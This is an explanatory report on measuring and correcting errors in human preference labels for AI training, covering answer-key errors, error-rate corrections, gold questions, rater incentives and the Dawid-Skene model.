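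Researchers can also create gold labels by planting errors. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a test in which researchers inserted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one answer from each pair of similar long answers. Three human annotators picked the better answer 77% of the time on average, excluding ties. Planting errors takes little work, but raters may find a swapped date easier or harder to notice than the errors models make.

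### Errors in answer keys

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects, shows that an expert-written answer key can contain many errors. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. The organisers also looked for questions that leading models failed, and models are likely to fail a question whose key is wrong.

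FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research, later checked the chemistry and biology questions against published studies. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that it found wrong or misleading answers to about 29% of them. In their own review, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those three fields rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. Part of the difference between published error rates therefore comes from the rule for counting disagreements.

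Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several AI models attempted the question up to eight times. An internal group of experts then decided whether to keep the question unchanged. If it seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose between them or combined them. They kept 668 questions unchanged and placed 1,143 in the revised set, while the validity of 689 remained uncertain. Some questions in the revised set had a fault only in the worked solution, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

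One question was about a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. Respondents had to state how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The answer in the key was less than 100% of the time, because of small rounding differences in the hardware, but the correct theoretical answer is exactly 100%. Among questions that failed the initial check, the experts marked 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers as wrong. In engineering and the humanities, they usually could not decide.

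Models' overall accuracy rose by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised exam. On questions where Zhai and colleagues had edited the question or answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. These gains are some evidence that the corrections are right, but they probably overstate how much the exam improved, because the reviewers had used models' answers to help find suspect answer keys and propose corrections.

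Errors in gold labels distort the measured accuracy of lay raters. Suppose lay raters choose the correct answer with probability a, and the gold label is wrong with probability e, independently of the lay raters' mistakes. The two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong, so measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 15% of gold labels are wrong and these errors are independent of lay raters' errors, a true lay accuracy of 80% appears as 71%, and 40% appears as 43%. Independent errors pull measured accuracy towards 50%, so good lay raters look worse and misleading pairs look less misleading. If experts fall for the same confident errors as lay raters, measured lay accuracy can be much too high.

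### Random and targeted checks

In the earlier example of 1,000 preference pairs, lay raters were right on 80% of the 600 plain pairs and 40% of the 400 confident-error pairs. Nobody can select the confident-error pairs in advance, because that requires knowing which answer is false. But if experts label 250 pairs drawn at random, about 100 will turn out to be confident-error pairs. An accuracy p estimated from n labels has a 95% margin of error of about

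1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.4 and n = 100, the margin is 9.6 points. The experts' labels would give an estimated lay accuracy of 40% on these pairs, plus or minus about 10 points, and 80% on the 150 plain pairs, plus or minus about 6 points. The overall average of 64% does not show this difference, so experts should record how confident each answer sounds as well as whether it is correct.

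Checking a random sample of pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the lay error rate, but experts end up labeling many pairs that lay raters judged correctly. Experts find more errors when the sample includes more of the pairs that look suspicious. Suppose a screening program marks 200 of 1,000 pairs as suspicious, and lay raters are wrong on 60% of these and 30% of the other 800. If experts label 100 pairs from each group, they will find about 90 errors (60 + 30), compared with about 72 if they label 200 pairs chosen at random.

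The raw error rate of 90 in 200, or 45%, is well above the true rate of 36%. To correct it, the developer divides each result by its chance of selection. A suspicious pair had a one-in-two chance, so it counts twice, and any other pair had a one-in-eight chance, so it counts eight times. With 60 errors in suspicious pairs and 30 in the others, the estimate is 60 × 2 + 30 × 8 = 360 errors in 1,000 pairs, which matches the true rate.

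*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Pinterest. Each day the system samples posts with a probability that rises with their views and a computer-generated risk score, then weights each result by one over that probability. A small minimum weight gives even low-risk posts some chance of selection, because reweighting cannot account for violations among posts that have no chance of being reviewed.

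Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted items can dominate it. Pinterest tracks this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is 1,000² / (100 × 2² + 100 × 8²), so the 200 targeted labels estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 147 random ones would. When errors are rare, targeting can improve even the overall estimate, because a random sample may contain hardly any errors.

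### Correcting an error rate with the Rogan-Gladen formula

Suppose lay raters have marked each answer in a large set as true or false, and the developer wants to know what share is really false. The Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, uses two numbers from the spot check. Sensitivity, s, is the share of false answers that lay raters mark as false. Specificity, c, is the share of true answers that they mark as true.

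If θ is the true share of false answers, lay raters correctly flag a share θs and wrongly flag a share (1 − θ)(1 − c). The total share flagged is

f = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

If raters flag 20% of answers as false, with sensitivity 0.5 and specificity 0.95, the actual share of false answers is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05), or 33%. In a set of 1,000 answers, about 333 are false, and raters catch about 167 of them. They also flag about 33 of the 667 true answers, which brings the total to 200.

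The result depends heavily on the denominator, which is 0.45 here. It would be 1 for perfect raters and 0 for raters whose flags are unrelated to the truth. If the true sensitivity were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the estimate would be 43%, and at 0.6 it would be 27%. A spot check containing 100 false answers is too small to rule out either value with much confidence.

The formula also fails when raters flag very little. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of known problem patterns, and notes that no correction can recover the true rate if such a judge flags nothing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so false alarms alone would produce a flagging rate of about 3.2%. Below that rate the formula gives a negative number, which the researchers replaced with zero. Simulations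 in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) showed that this replacement makes estimates too high on average when the true rate is at most 5% and specificity is at most 95%.

The formula's main assumption is that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the spot check and in the full set. This fails if lay raters miss a larger share of the errors in some answers than in others, and the resulting error can be large. In Hosking and colleagues' study, described above, lay raters caught at most 21% of the errors in answers written without a style instruction. If a developer applied that sensitivity to the authoritative answers, in which lay raters flagged 2.2%, and assumed no false alarms, the corrected error rate would be about 10%. By Hosking and colleagues' own labels, it was 24.6%. The developer would conclude that an authoritative tone halves the error rate from 20.3%, although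 there was no such fall in those labels.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of reversal with AI judges. On biology questions, the denominator for one judge was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. A comparison that used one model's calibration for both favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating the error rates separately for each model before sharing them across models. A developer should therefore recalibrate lay raters whenever preference training has changed the assistant's style.

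### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, does not require sensitivity or specificity. Experts label a random sample of the answers that lay raters have judged, and the developer computes

corrected average = lay average on all answers + mean of (expert label − lay label) in the sample.

Suppose lay raters flag 20% of 10,000 answers as false, and experts check 300 chosen at random. In this sample, the experts find that 35% are false, while the lay raters had flagged 22%. Adding the 13-point difference to the lay rate of 20% for the full set gives a corrected rate of 33%. This is lower than the experts' 35% because the method adjusts for the sample containing, by chance, a larger share of flagged answers than the full set.

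Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two corrections for AI judges, but the mathematics is the same for lay raters. They show that the prediction-powered estimate is unbiased even if the cheap labels are poor, because poor labels only widen its margin of error. They also prove that, in large samples, its variance is smaller than that of the Rogan-Gladen estimate from the same data. A refined version multiplies the lay raters' contribution by a number λ, chosen to make the margin as small as possible:

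expert average in the sample + λ × (lay average on all answers − lay average in the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the lay raters. Using Chen, Lu and colleagues' variance formulas, the example with a true rate of 33%, sensitivity of 0.5 and specificity of 0.95 gives these 95% margins:

| Estimate from 300 expert labels and 10,000 lay ratings | Margin of error |
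|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±5.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ±4.5 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise here than an estimate that ignores the 10,000 lay ratings. It is more useful when the developer knows the raters' sensitivity and specificity well and has no expert labels for the new answers, but it then depends on those rates staying the same. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need that assumption, because it uses expert labels to measure the lay ratings' average error in the set of interest. Those labels must come from a random sample of that set, or from a targeted sample with known selection probabilities and appropriate weights. Its gain in precision is modest in this example because the lay raters miss half of the incorrect answers, so their ratings add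 little to the expert labels.

Neither method can detect errors in the gold labels. The corrected figure estimates what the experts would say about the full set, even if they are wrong about 15% of the answers.

### Why a corrected average leaves individual labels wrong

After the Rogan-Gladen correction, the developer knows that about 333 of 1,000 answers are false, although lay raters flagged only 200. A flagged answer has an 83% chance of being false and an unflagged one a 21% chance, so about 167 of the 800 unflagged answers are false. The formula does not identify which ones, because it treats every answer within a group the same.

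Prediction-powered inference has the same limitation. Adding its 13-point correction to every answer's rating would not change the difference between the two ratings in a preference pair, so a reward model would learn the same thing from the corrected ratings as from the original ones.

A developer can improve the correction by estimating it separately for kinds of answer that can be recognized from the text, such as assertive and hesitant ones. This changes how assertive answers compare with hesitant ones, but not how two assertive answers rank against each other. To reverse the label on a particular pair, the developer needs evidence about that pair, such as an expert's judgment or a search of reliable sources.

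### Sending experts the items that need them

An expert's verdict corrects only the answers the expert sees, so the choice of which answers to review matters more for training data than for estimating an average. Unexpected disagreement is a common clue that a label may be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice statistics question on which at most one of its AI models matched the answer key. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam and none in two other exams. Many of the other flagged questions were hard or depended on an image. The check could not find a wrong key that two or more models agreed with.

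A model's confidence can also help identify which items people should check. Zhai and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was strongly associated with faults in the questions and answer keys of Humanity's Last Exam. Jain and colleagues used an AI checker's confidence to help choose which sentences to give to people.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues used a small number of human labels to guide AI judges in labelling more pairs. In each of eight rounds, they tested their reward model on human-verified pairs and noted where it was wrong or unsure. They then retrieved similar unverified pairs, taking up to eight for each mistake and fewer where the model was confidently right. AI judges labelled these, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

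In a single-round test, filtering the data with unguided AI judges raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for human curation. Adding the human-verified examples improved on unguided AI labelling by 0.9 points. These results support using verified labels as guides, but the experiment did not compare experts working on the model's weak spots with experts working on random pairs.

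Sending experts only the pairs on which a reward model disagrees with its own lay training labels can miss errors that the model learned from those labels. In the 1,000-pair example, the model trained on single lay ratings ranked every plain pair correctly and every confident-error pair incorrectly. It would therefore disagree with the 120 wrong lay labels among the plain pairs and the 160 correct ones among the confident-error pairs. Experts would review these 280 pairs and find 120 errors, but they would never see the 240 confident-error pairs that both the lay raters and the model got wrong. Comparing the model with verified labels, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues did, can expose such errors if the verified set includes confident-error pairs.

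## Screening raters with gold questions

A developer with verified labels can also use them to test raters, usually by mixing gold questions, which are items with known answers, into their ordinary work. Raters who get too many wrong may lose a bonus or the job, and the developer may discard their labels. Gold questions are cheap because one verified answer can test hundreds of raters. But they select for whatever ability they test, which may not be noticing factual errors.

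### Writing and scoring gold questions

*SemStyle* (2018), a study of image captions, used a typical set-up on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower. The researchers labelled a few clear examples themselves to use as gold questions. The platform mixed these into each rater's work and required at least 70% accuracy on them. The researchers revised or removed gold questions that raters kept getting wrong, and added new ones from items on which all three raters had agreed. They needed a good supply because the platform never showed a rater the same gold question twice, and a rater who had seen them all could do no more work.

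These rules make sense if a question that most raters fail is probably a bad question, but a question that tests whether raters notice a factual error may be good even if most of them fail it. In the earlier 1,000-pair example, a rater picks the correct answer in 80% of the 600 plain pairs and 40% of the 400 confident-error pairs. If three raters judge every pair independently, they will agree unanimously on about 424 pairs and be wrong on 91 of them, mostly confident-error pairs. Turning all 424 into gold questions would make more than a fifth of the answer key wrong, and raters would lose marks for correct answers. Deleting the questions that raters often fail would then remove many of the confident-error pairs that had a correct key. It is safer to have an expert recheck these questions and keep the ones whose key is right.

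Developers can also generate gold questions by altering existing items. *QAScore* (2022), a study of computer-generated questions, gave raters batches of 20 questions to score. Eleven came from the systems under study and nine were controls, including repeats and deliberately bad versions. A careful rater should score a repeat about the same as the original and a bad version lower. Batches that passed these checks usually took raters longer than batches that failed. To test factual accuracy, a program can change a date or a dose in a correct answer, as in the planted-error test described earlier. If it also makes the false version sound more confident than the true one, the two versions form a confident-error pair with a known answer.

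The answer key needs to be balanced as well as correct. Ipeirotis (2011) gives the example of a rater who labelled nearly every website G (the film rating for general audiences), getting 99.9% of the G sites right but recognising only 0.8% of the X-rated ones. This rater would score 90% if 90% of the gold questions were G sites, but only 50%, the same as guessing, if half were. For preference pairs, the correct answer should be on the left as often as on the right, and shorter as often as longer, so that raters can't pass by habitually choosing one side or length.

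### What a pass mark selects for

Suppose a rater must answer at least 8 of 10 gold questions correctly. If the rater gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰,

where the terms stand for eight, nine and ten correct answers. The table compares this test with one that has the same pass mark but twice as many questions.

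| Rater's accuracy on the gold questions | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% (guessing) | 5% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 17% | 5% |
| 80% | 68% | 63% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |

Ten questions are enough to screen out most guessers. They are worse at separating decent raters from excellent ones, and repeated tests add to this problem. A rater with 90% accuracy who must pass a new ten-question test every week has a 69% chance of passing all of them for five weeks. Errors in the answer key also make good raters more likely to fail. If 15% of the key is wrong, this rater's chance of passing a single test falls from 93% to 62%.

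The choice of questions matters even more than their number. The same rater from the 1,000-pair example passes 68% of the time if all ten gold questions are plain pairs, but 1% of the time if they are all confident-error pairs. With six plain pairs and four confident-error pairs, the same proportions as in the full set, the rater passes 21% of the time.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 900 are like the raters in the example. The other 100 habitually check facts and are right on 90% of plain pairs and 80% of confident-error pairs. About 703 people pass a test made of plain pairs, and 13% of them are fact-checkers, only slightly more than the 10% among the applicants. Only about 79 people pass a test made of confident-error pairs, but 86% of them are fact-checkers. The developer gets a much better group of raters with the second test but turns away more than nine in ten applicants, including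 32 of the 100 fact-checkers.

### How many gold questions are enough

Every gold question takes up time that the rater could have spent on an item whose answer the developer does not know. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for tasks in which people estimate a quantity, such as a price. In their simplest model, each answer is the true value plus the rater's personal bias plus random noise. The developer estimates each rater's bias from k control questions, subtracts it from the rater's other answers, and averages the results. If r people answer each ordinary item and the noise has variance σ², the average squared error is

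(σ² / r) · (1 + 1/k).

More control questions reduce the 1/k term, but they also reduce r. If each rater answers ℓ items in total, r is proportional to ℓ − k, so the developer should minimise (1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k). The best k is close to the square root of ℓ. It is 9 for 100 items per rater and 19 for 400. When raters also differ in how noisy they are, the best k for 100 items rises to about 15. At the best k, the remaining uncertainty about the raters reduces accuracy as much as losing another k labels per rater would.

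A developer needs far fewer control questions if raters' answers to the ordinary items are also used to estimate their biases. In the simplest model, with as many raters as ordinary items, the best number of control questions per rater is about the number of answers each rater gives divided by the square root of the number of ordinary items. With 100 answers per rater and 10,000 items, that is one control question. But the reduction depends on the right model of how raters err. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased raters and analysed their answers with a model that assumed no bias, the method needed almost half of all questions to be controls, and it did worse than scoring raters on the control questions alone.

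Their data on real prices show why some known answers are necessary. When 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, they all tended to guess too low. Comparing the students with one another could not have revealed this bias, because lower prices would have produced the same estimates. Similarly, if raters share a preference for confident false answers, someone has to check the facts to detect it.

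The square-root rule does not carry over directly to preference pairs because the label is a choice rather than a quantity, so a developer cannot simply subtract a bias. If a rater scores 80% on ten gold questions, the 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points. With 100 questions, it is about 8 points. To measure a rater's accuracy separately on plain pairs and confident-error pairs, a developer needs enough gold questions of each kind.

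*Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated choosing raters for two-option questions, with 31 raters, 1,000 items and ten control questions. A method that allowed for the uncertainty in each rater's score picked fewer than ten raters, and their combined answers were more accurate than those of the larger group the budget allowed. Every selection method tested improved with more control questions. But the simulation gave each rater a single reliability for all items, so it could not represent raters who are good at plain pairs and bad at confident-error pairs.

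### When raters recognise the gold

Raters can learn which questions are gold, especially if the pool is small. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that developers with few gold questions end up repeating them, and workers then flag them. Suppose 1,000 raters each see ten questions from a pool of 100. Each gold question will reach about 100 raters, while an ordinary pair may reach only five. If 20 raters compare the questions they saw, a typical gold question will come up twice, but an ordinary pair will rarely come up more than once. Any item that two of them remember is therefore probably gold.

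Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a system that exploits this weakness. Workers install a browser plug-in that shares information through a server, and the system infers which questions are likely to be gold. It still works when the developer randomises the questions or generates them by program. In an experiment with data from a real platform, workers who used the system spent more time on the questions it flagged without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. This is reassuring for a developer who only wants careful work, but if raters take extra care over gold questions, their scores will overstate their accuracy on the rest, and any later correction based on those scores will be too small.

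The obvious defence is a large pool of gold questions that changes often. Google's patent application *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes a system that picks new gold questions using workers' responses and past accuracy, and retires questions that are old or seem too subjective. An expert should review each factual question before the system adds or removes it, since raters may disagree either because the question is a matter of taste or because only some of them noticed the error.

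### Attention checks and golden questions

An attention check tests only whether a rater is reading. It is often an instruction, such as "select the first option", hidden among the ordinary questions. It can catch people who click at random, but Hosking and colleagues' raters passed more than 97% of their attention checks and still missed most of the factual errors. A gold question about a drug dose also requires attention, but the rater has to know the dose or look it up to answer correctly.

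Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, compared attention checks with gold questions for preference data. Their theory treats the problem as what economists call a principal-agent model. The company is the principal and the rater is the agent, who chooses how much effort to make. The company cannot see this effort. It estimates the effort from the rater's answers to n golden questions and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a test. In one version of the model, effort is the share of pairs that the rater judges carefully instead of tossing a coin. In another, it is a number θ between 0 and 1 in the Bradley-Terry formula:

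P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ · (r(A) − r(B))).

At θ = 1 the rater chooses as the usual formula predicts, and at θ = 0 the rater chooses at random.

Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when raters can adjust their effort, the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. It would fall exponentially if a good rater's effort were fixed. But raters who know that good work is reliably rewarded on a long test can ease off a little and still expect to pass, so they settle close to the pass mark, where luck still matters. If the slower rate held for short tests, going from 10 golden questions to 100 would reduce the variance by a factor of about 4.5. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred.

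They also conclude that golden questions should have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the work. They find candidates by running a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keeping those on which it is most confident, ideally with experts making the final selection. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model's choice matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident, but this doesn't show that those choices were factually correct. In the 1,000-pair example, a reward model trained on single lay ratings gives its favoured answer a probability of 80% in plain pairs and 60% in confident-error pairs, so selecting the most confident pairs would leave no confident-error pairs in the test.

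The researchers recruited 90 people through Prolific. Each judged nine pairs, two of which were golden, and earned a bonus worth half the base payment for getting both golden pairs right. Half the participants saw ordinary-looking golden pairs. The others saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. The researchers then compared the two groups' accuracy on the other seven pairs.

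| Type of golden question | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from weaker ones more clearly, but the evidence is thin. Each of the seven pairs is worth 14 points of a rater's score, so the difference between the two gaps is less than a third of a pair per rater. Raters were also asked to choose the safer response, not the true one, and the researchers kept only pairs on which a reward model strongly agreed with the recorded label. The results support using ordinary-looking questions to find careful raters, but do not show that these questions find raters who notice factual errors.

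In one of the instructed questions, the user wanted to make an ex feel bad on social media, and the added line told raters to select the response that explained how. A rater who overlooked that line and chose the safer response would have failed for inattention, despite judging the responses correctly.

### Checking and paying raters

In a companion study, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, asked how many of a rater's labels an expert must inspect to tell careful work from careless work. They derive a best case that no inspection method can beat. The chance of passing a careless rater plus the chance of failing a careful one is at least

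½ · e^(−nD),

where n is the number of inspected labels and D measures how different the two raters' labels look on average. On three preference datasets, it took between 100 and 500 labels to bring this total down to a reasonable level. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would mean inspecting a few hundred of them, and the company might as well pay the experts to do the rating. On a fourth dataset, where one answer was usually clearly better, far fewer labels were enough.

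Their formula for agreement with an expert explains why. Let η be the share of pairs that the rater judges carefully, p the chance that a careful rater prefers answer A, and q the chance that the expert does. The two agree with probability

½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½).

If p and q are both 0.95, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and one who always guesses agrees 50% of the time. If both are 0.6, the careful rater agrees only 52% of the time, which is almost impossible to tell from guessing. On confident-error pairs, a careful rater can agree with the expert less often than a guesser does. For example, if a careful lay rater picks the correct answer 40% of the time and the expert picks it 95% of the time, the careful rater agrees with the expert 41% of the time and the guesser 50%. A developer who used such pairs to measure effort would penalize careful raters.

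Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing raters some pairs twice and checking whether they make the same choice. This needs no experts and does not penalise unusual tastes. In their model, a rater's two choices match with probability ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where η is the share of the time the rater is careful and δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. With δ = 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats 95% of choices, and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 86%. On a dataset where most preferences were close to even, repeat ratings identified careless raters better than even the best possible expert inspection. But the model assumes that careless raters choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either would repeat every choice and so appear careful.

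The companion study also compares ways of paying raters. It considers the company's shortfall from what it could achieve if it saw the rater's effort directly. As the number of checked labels, n, grows, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a single bonus for passing, and to 1/n with pay that rises steadily with the score. Going from 10 to 100 checked labels would cut the shortfall by a factor of about 4.5 with the single bonus and 10 with the rising pay. These rates apply to large numbers of checks, so the figures are only a rough guide.

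Payment can also encourage raters to admit what they don't know. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes one scheme in which raters may skip questions. Each control question they skip lowers their pay, and each one they get right multiplies it. In another scheme, raters state how confident they are in each option. Such schemes can keep guesses out of the data, but they are less effective against confident errors, because a rater who feels sure of the wrong answer has no reason to skip.

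### Why consistency is not accuracy

People often reverse their own preferences, even between answers to their own questions. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had first called it slightly better.

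On factual questions, inconsistency puts a ceiling on accuracy. If a rater picks the correct answer with probability a and judges afresh each time, two ratings of the same pair match with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

This is 68% for both a = 0.8 and a = 0.2, so a rater who repeats 68% of choices is right at most 80% of the time, and possibly only 20%. A rater who always prefers the surer-sounding answer is perfectly consistent but gets every confident-error pair wrong. Agreement between different raters has the same weakness. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, argue that such agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for high-quality labels.

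Repeat ratings are still a cheap way to find people who click at random. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They estimate that judging one rater takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. At those rates, a rater has to complete roughly 200 to 400 items before the check is reliable, so it doesn't work for people who do only a few tasks.

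The choice of items to repeat also matters. In the PRISM data, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in which a rater had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these cases the rater had no real basis for a preference in the content. Someone who scores greetings erratically may still be good at spotting a wrong date, so a check meant for factual work should repeat pairs that differ in correctness.

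### What filtering does to the data

Filtering can remove a large part of a dataset. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* began with 972 judgments and removed 151 because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. Its reward-model experiments then used only 291 pairs with strong preferences, because slight preferences had proved unstable. The remaining labels are more reliable, but a model tested only on clear cases may score better than it would on close ones.

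Filtering can also change the verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. These raters never saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores were no more alike within a theme than across themes.

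The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The researchers simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and labeling it harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts compared with drawing from all raters, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11.

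These results show that a consistency filter changes the labels, but they don't show that the filtered labels are better. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt the same high score would look very consistent, while one who distinguishes a request for help from a request for methods might look inconsistent. Some of the flips may also be unrelated to consistency, because using any half of the raters would change the label on a few prompts close to the threshold. The 13-point difference is stronger evidence that the two groups judge differently. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

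Raters' age, education, politics, religion and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, although small effects remain possible, so a developer cannot use these traits to predict who will fail such a filter. The filter can still exclude a point of view. In PluriHarms, it would mostly remove lenient raters, and a reward model trained on the remaining raters' judgments would probably learn a stricter standard of harm.

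Screening for factual accuracy can have a similar side effect. Someone who fails gold questions about drug doses may be an excellent judge of whether an explanation is clear, and patients' opinions on clarity may matter most. If the developer splits the rating task as Coyne recommends, these raters can still judge clarity and tone.

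## Estimating reliability from agreement between raters

Gold questions take up raters' time, and experts have to check the answers. Ordinary ratings also contain some information about reliability, because a careless rater disagrees with the others more often than a careful one. Several statistical methods use these disagreements to estimate each rater's reliability and the correct labels together, without any gold labels. They work well when raters make mistakes independently. But when most raters share a bias, they can score the biased raters as more reliable than the accurate ones.

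### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which dealt with patient records. Several people may record conflicting information about the same patient, and nobody may know which version is true. Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the truth, by treating it as a hidden quantity that influences everyone's response.

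Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) formulate the model for preference pairs in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, as part of a training method called RGPO. They use three labels, one for each answer and one for a tie, but two are enough to show how the model works. Let the true label of a pair be A if answer A is correct and B if answer B is correct. Let π(t) be the share of pairs whose true label is t, and C_j(t, k) the probability that rater j gives label k when the true label is t. The four values of C_j form rater j's confusion matrix, and each row sums to 1.

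A confusion matrix contains more information than a single accuracy figure. Ipeirotis's rater labelled nearly every website G, so a G label from this rater barely changes the odds that the site is really G. An X label raises the odds in favour of X eightfold, because the rater says X for 0.8% of X-rated sites and 0.1% of G sites. One accuracy figure per rater may be enough for preference pairs if the correct answer is on the left as often as on the right. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes this simplification, and most of the examples below use it.

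If y_ij is rater j's label for pair i, the probability of all the votes on that pair is

P(votes on pair i) = Σ_t π(t) · Π_j C_j(t, y_ij).

The product is over the raters who judged the pair, and the sum is over the two possible true labels. Multiplying these probabilities across all pairs gives the likelihood of the dataset. Fitting the model means finding the π and C that maximize it.

The product in the formula assumes conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, one rater's mistake does not make another's more or less likely. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that the model also assumes each rater behaves the same way throughout, so that only the true label of an item affects the response.

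The method needs at least three raters. Two raters choosing between two labels can produce four patterns of votes, which give three independent frequencies, but the model then has five unknowns: the share of items whose true label is the first one, and two error rates for each rater. Three raters give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate them but not to test whether the raters make mistakes independently.

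The error rates depend on the true labels, and the true labels depend on the error rates. Dawid and Skene got around this with expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between the two. The expectation step uses the current error rates to calculate the probability that t is the true label of pair i:

γ_i(t) = π(t) · Π_j C_j(t, y_ij) / (the same expression summed over both labels).

The maximization step uses these probabilities to update the error rates:

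C_j(t, k) = (sum of γ_i(t) over the pairs that rater j labelled k) / (sum of γ_i(t) over all pairs that rater j judged).

The new π(t) is the average of γ_i(t) over all pairs. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

### One round of the calculation

Suppose three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 judge a pair in which A and B are equally likely to be correct. The best rater chooses A and the other two choose B. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is correct and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is correct. The probability that A is correct is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, so the model selects A, although a majority vote would select B.

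In the maximization step, the best rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer on this pair, and the other two get 0.2 each. Each rater's new accuracy is their average credit over all the pairs they judged.

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, show that the expectation step is a weighted vote. When each rater has a single accuracy a, the weight is log(a / (1 − a)), which is 2.20 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.41 for 0.6. It takes six of the weaker raters to outvote one of the stronger. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. A rater who is right only 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so their vote for one label counts as evidence for the other.

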